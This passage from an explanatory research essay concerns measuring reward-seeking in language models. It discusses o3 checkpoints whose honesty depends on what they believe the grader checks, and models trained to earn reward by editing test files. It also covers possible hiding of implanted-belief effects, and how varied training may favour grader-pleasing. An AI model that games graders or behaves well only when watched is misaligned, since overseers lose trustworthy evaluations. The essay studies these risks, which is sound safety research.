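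The late checkpoint can therefore look honest or dishonest depending on what it believes about its grader. If it recognises that a test is checking for honesty, it could pass and still be dishonest elsewhere. Correcting its dishonest answers might not solve the problem either, because it could learn that graders check for honesty in such cases and become no more honest where it expects no check.

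A model that is trying to serve the developer could also show this gap. OpenAI builds the grader, so such a model might treat what the grader rewards as better evidence of what the company really wants than a statement by its leaders. The reasoning in the transcript was about whether the tests would pass, which counts against this explanation in that case, but a few transcripts can't show how common either motive is.

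### Whether the measurement can be trusted

To check the method on models with a known motive, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, every copy sided with the authority it had been trained to please. For list expressions, the copy trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when users were the rival authority.

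On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users sided slightly with the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this to the copy rather than the method, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and the training to please users had taken hold less firmly than the other two kinds. The copy had still moved towards users compared with the original model. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the sign of a single gap can mislead. A change in the gap between two versions of the same model is better evidence, and the main o3 result is such a change.

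Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more models, which it had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks until they learned to earn reward by editing the test files. The average gap for list expressions rose from 33 to 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that the gpt-oss model sought reward more strongly. The documents did not mention editing test files, so this model seems to have learned more than just how to edit them.

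Reward hacking, as researchers call this kind of exploit, differs from reward-seeking. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit without reasoning about a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

The method is better at detecting reward-seeking than at ruling it out. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap near zero in a new model might mean only that the model did not recall the documents during the task. Fine-tuning on the documents could also change a model in unintended ways. The o3 result comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks, and the tested checkpoints did not include the released o3. More capable models might notice that someone had implanted a belief and hide how they would otherwise act on it.

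The definition also groups together motives whose differences matter for safety. It covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid modification or gain influence later, so a large grader gap doesn't distinguish Cotra's sycophant from her schemer. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that caring about reward in the current episode is only one of several similar motives, and that some of the others are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks.

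When a chatbot learns from thumbs-up ratings, the user is the grader, so a test can't set the grader against users. A test of whether such a model pursues users' approval would have to set what users reward against something else, such as what the developer wants or what turns out to be good for users. One copy of the model might learn that users reward encouragement while the developer wants frankness, and the other copy the reverse. If the first copy praised the kiosk and the second warned its owner, their behaviour would be tracking approval. If both praised it, the more likely explanation would be a habit of the kind Turner describes. In a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers agreed that the technique could be used to study sycophancy, but said that the team had not explored its generality much.

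### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Varied training normally protects against learning the wrong rule. If the coin in CoinRun had appeared in different places during training, running to the right would have earned much less reward. But the approval rule earns reward however the training is varied, and *Physics of RL* gives a reason to think that variety could even favour it.

The post divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the grader and those that rely on local skill, meaning habits that work in that one environment. The average reward is

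p·s + (1 − p)·l

where p is the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking reasoning, s is the average reward of those attempts and l is the average reward of the rest. If training follows the slope of this expression, the log-odds of reward-seeking rise at a rate of p(1 − p)(s − l). Reward-seeking therefore spreads while s is greater than l, but very slowly at first if p is small. Meanwhile, practice improves both kinds of attempt, and it improves the more common kind faster. If p starts low, local skill gets nearly all the practice and can catch up before reward-seeking has spread.

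Adding environments changes the outcome if reasoning about graders transfers between environments and local skill does not. Suppose reward-seeking starts at 1% of attempts and leads by 0.4 in every environment until local skill catches up after 5 units of training time. Suppose also that each environment's push towards reward-seeking applies in full to all the others.

| Environments | Attempts with reward-seeking when its lead ends |
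|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02% |
| 20 | 1.6% |
| 54 | 50% |
| 100 | 99% |

If reward-seeking starts at 0.1% instead, reaching 50% takes about 506 environments. The fuller simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes to prevail, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

The result depends on assumptions, several of which the post calls unrealistic. It assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task through reward-seeking does not improve direct skill at it, or the reverse. It also requires reward-seeking to have an advantage on average and to transfer at least as well as direct skill. A model that already solves most tasks directly might gain nothing from thinking about its grader, in which case adding environments would not help reward-seeking spread.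 The post proposes testing the idea on small models in which researchers can measure or set the initial advantage, the speed of learning and the amount of transfer.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, presents a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers verified it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. One explanation is that spreading the same number of attempts over more environments leaves less practice for each habit specific to one environment, while a shared strategy can benefit from every attempt.

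The o3 experiment is consistent with this prediction but does not test it, because it compared checkpoints from a single run. It shows that reward-seeking grew during training, but not whether a narrower mix of tasks would have produced less of it. Testing the prediction would require separate runs with the same amount of computation but different numbers of environments, then measuring the grader gap in each.

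### Good traits can spread in the same way

Another commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Honesty could be another such pattern. If training in varied environments favours patterns that work in all of them, the result depends on which general patterns a model already has and which ones training rewards.

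In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good conduct generalises. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model generated realistic conversations, each testing a trait in one of twelve domains, along with criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, a user preparing a blog post cannot find a medical study that the assistant cited earlier, and asks about it. A good answer retracts the claim and does not invent another citation.

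The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two models with the same amount of computation. They trained the first on OpenAI's standard mix of tasks and the second on the same mix with 5% replaced by the trait conversations. On new conversations of the same kind, the first model averaged 0.406 and the second 0.607. The second model also scored higher on 44 of 53 independently constructed evaluations of alignment, safety and health advice. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

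The clearest evidence of generalisation comes from a model whose 5% consisted only of health conversations. It improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking in code. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the capital-city corrections did not make a model correct users on other topics. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason. OpenAI used far more capable models, reinforcement learning instead of imitation, and conversations that required judgement, not just a fixed kind of correction.

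Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and their own data. They reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, including improvements in domains outside the training data, but the effects were much weaker on the other models they tried. They suggest that their generated conversations were not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

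These results make it less likely that extensive reinforcement learning must end in reward-seeking, but they don't show what the improved models are pursuing. The conversations fit both "be honest and careful" and "act as graders of AI conduct like to see". A model that had learned the second rule would also do well on alignment evaluations, at least when it recognised them, and could avoid reward hacking in a test designed to catch it. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that trait training made a model more resistant to prompts and fine-tuning that encouraged bad behaviour, but they say isolating the cause needs further work. Contrastive documents could test more directly whether the traits depend on approval. Two copies of the trait-trained model would learn opposite things about whether the grader rewards honesty, and so would two copies of the baseline. If the traits don't depend on approval,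 the trait-trained copies should keep their promises at similar rates, and the gap between them should be smaller than the gap between the baseline copies.
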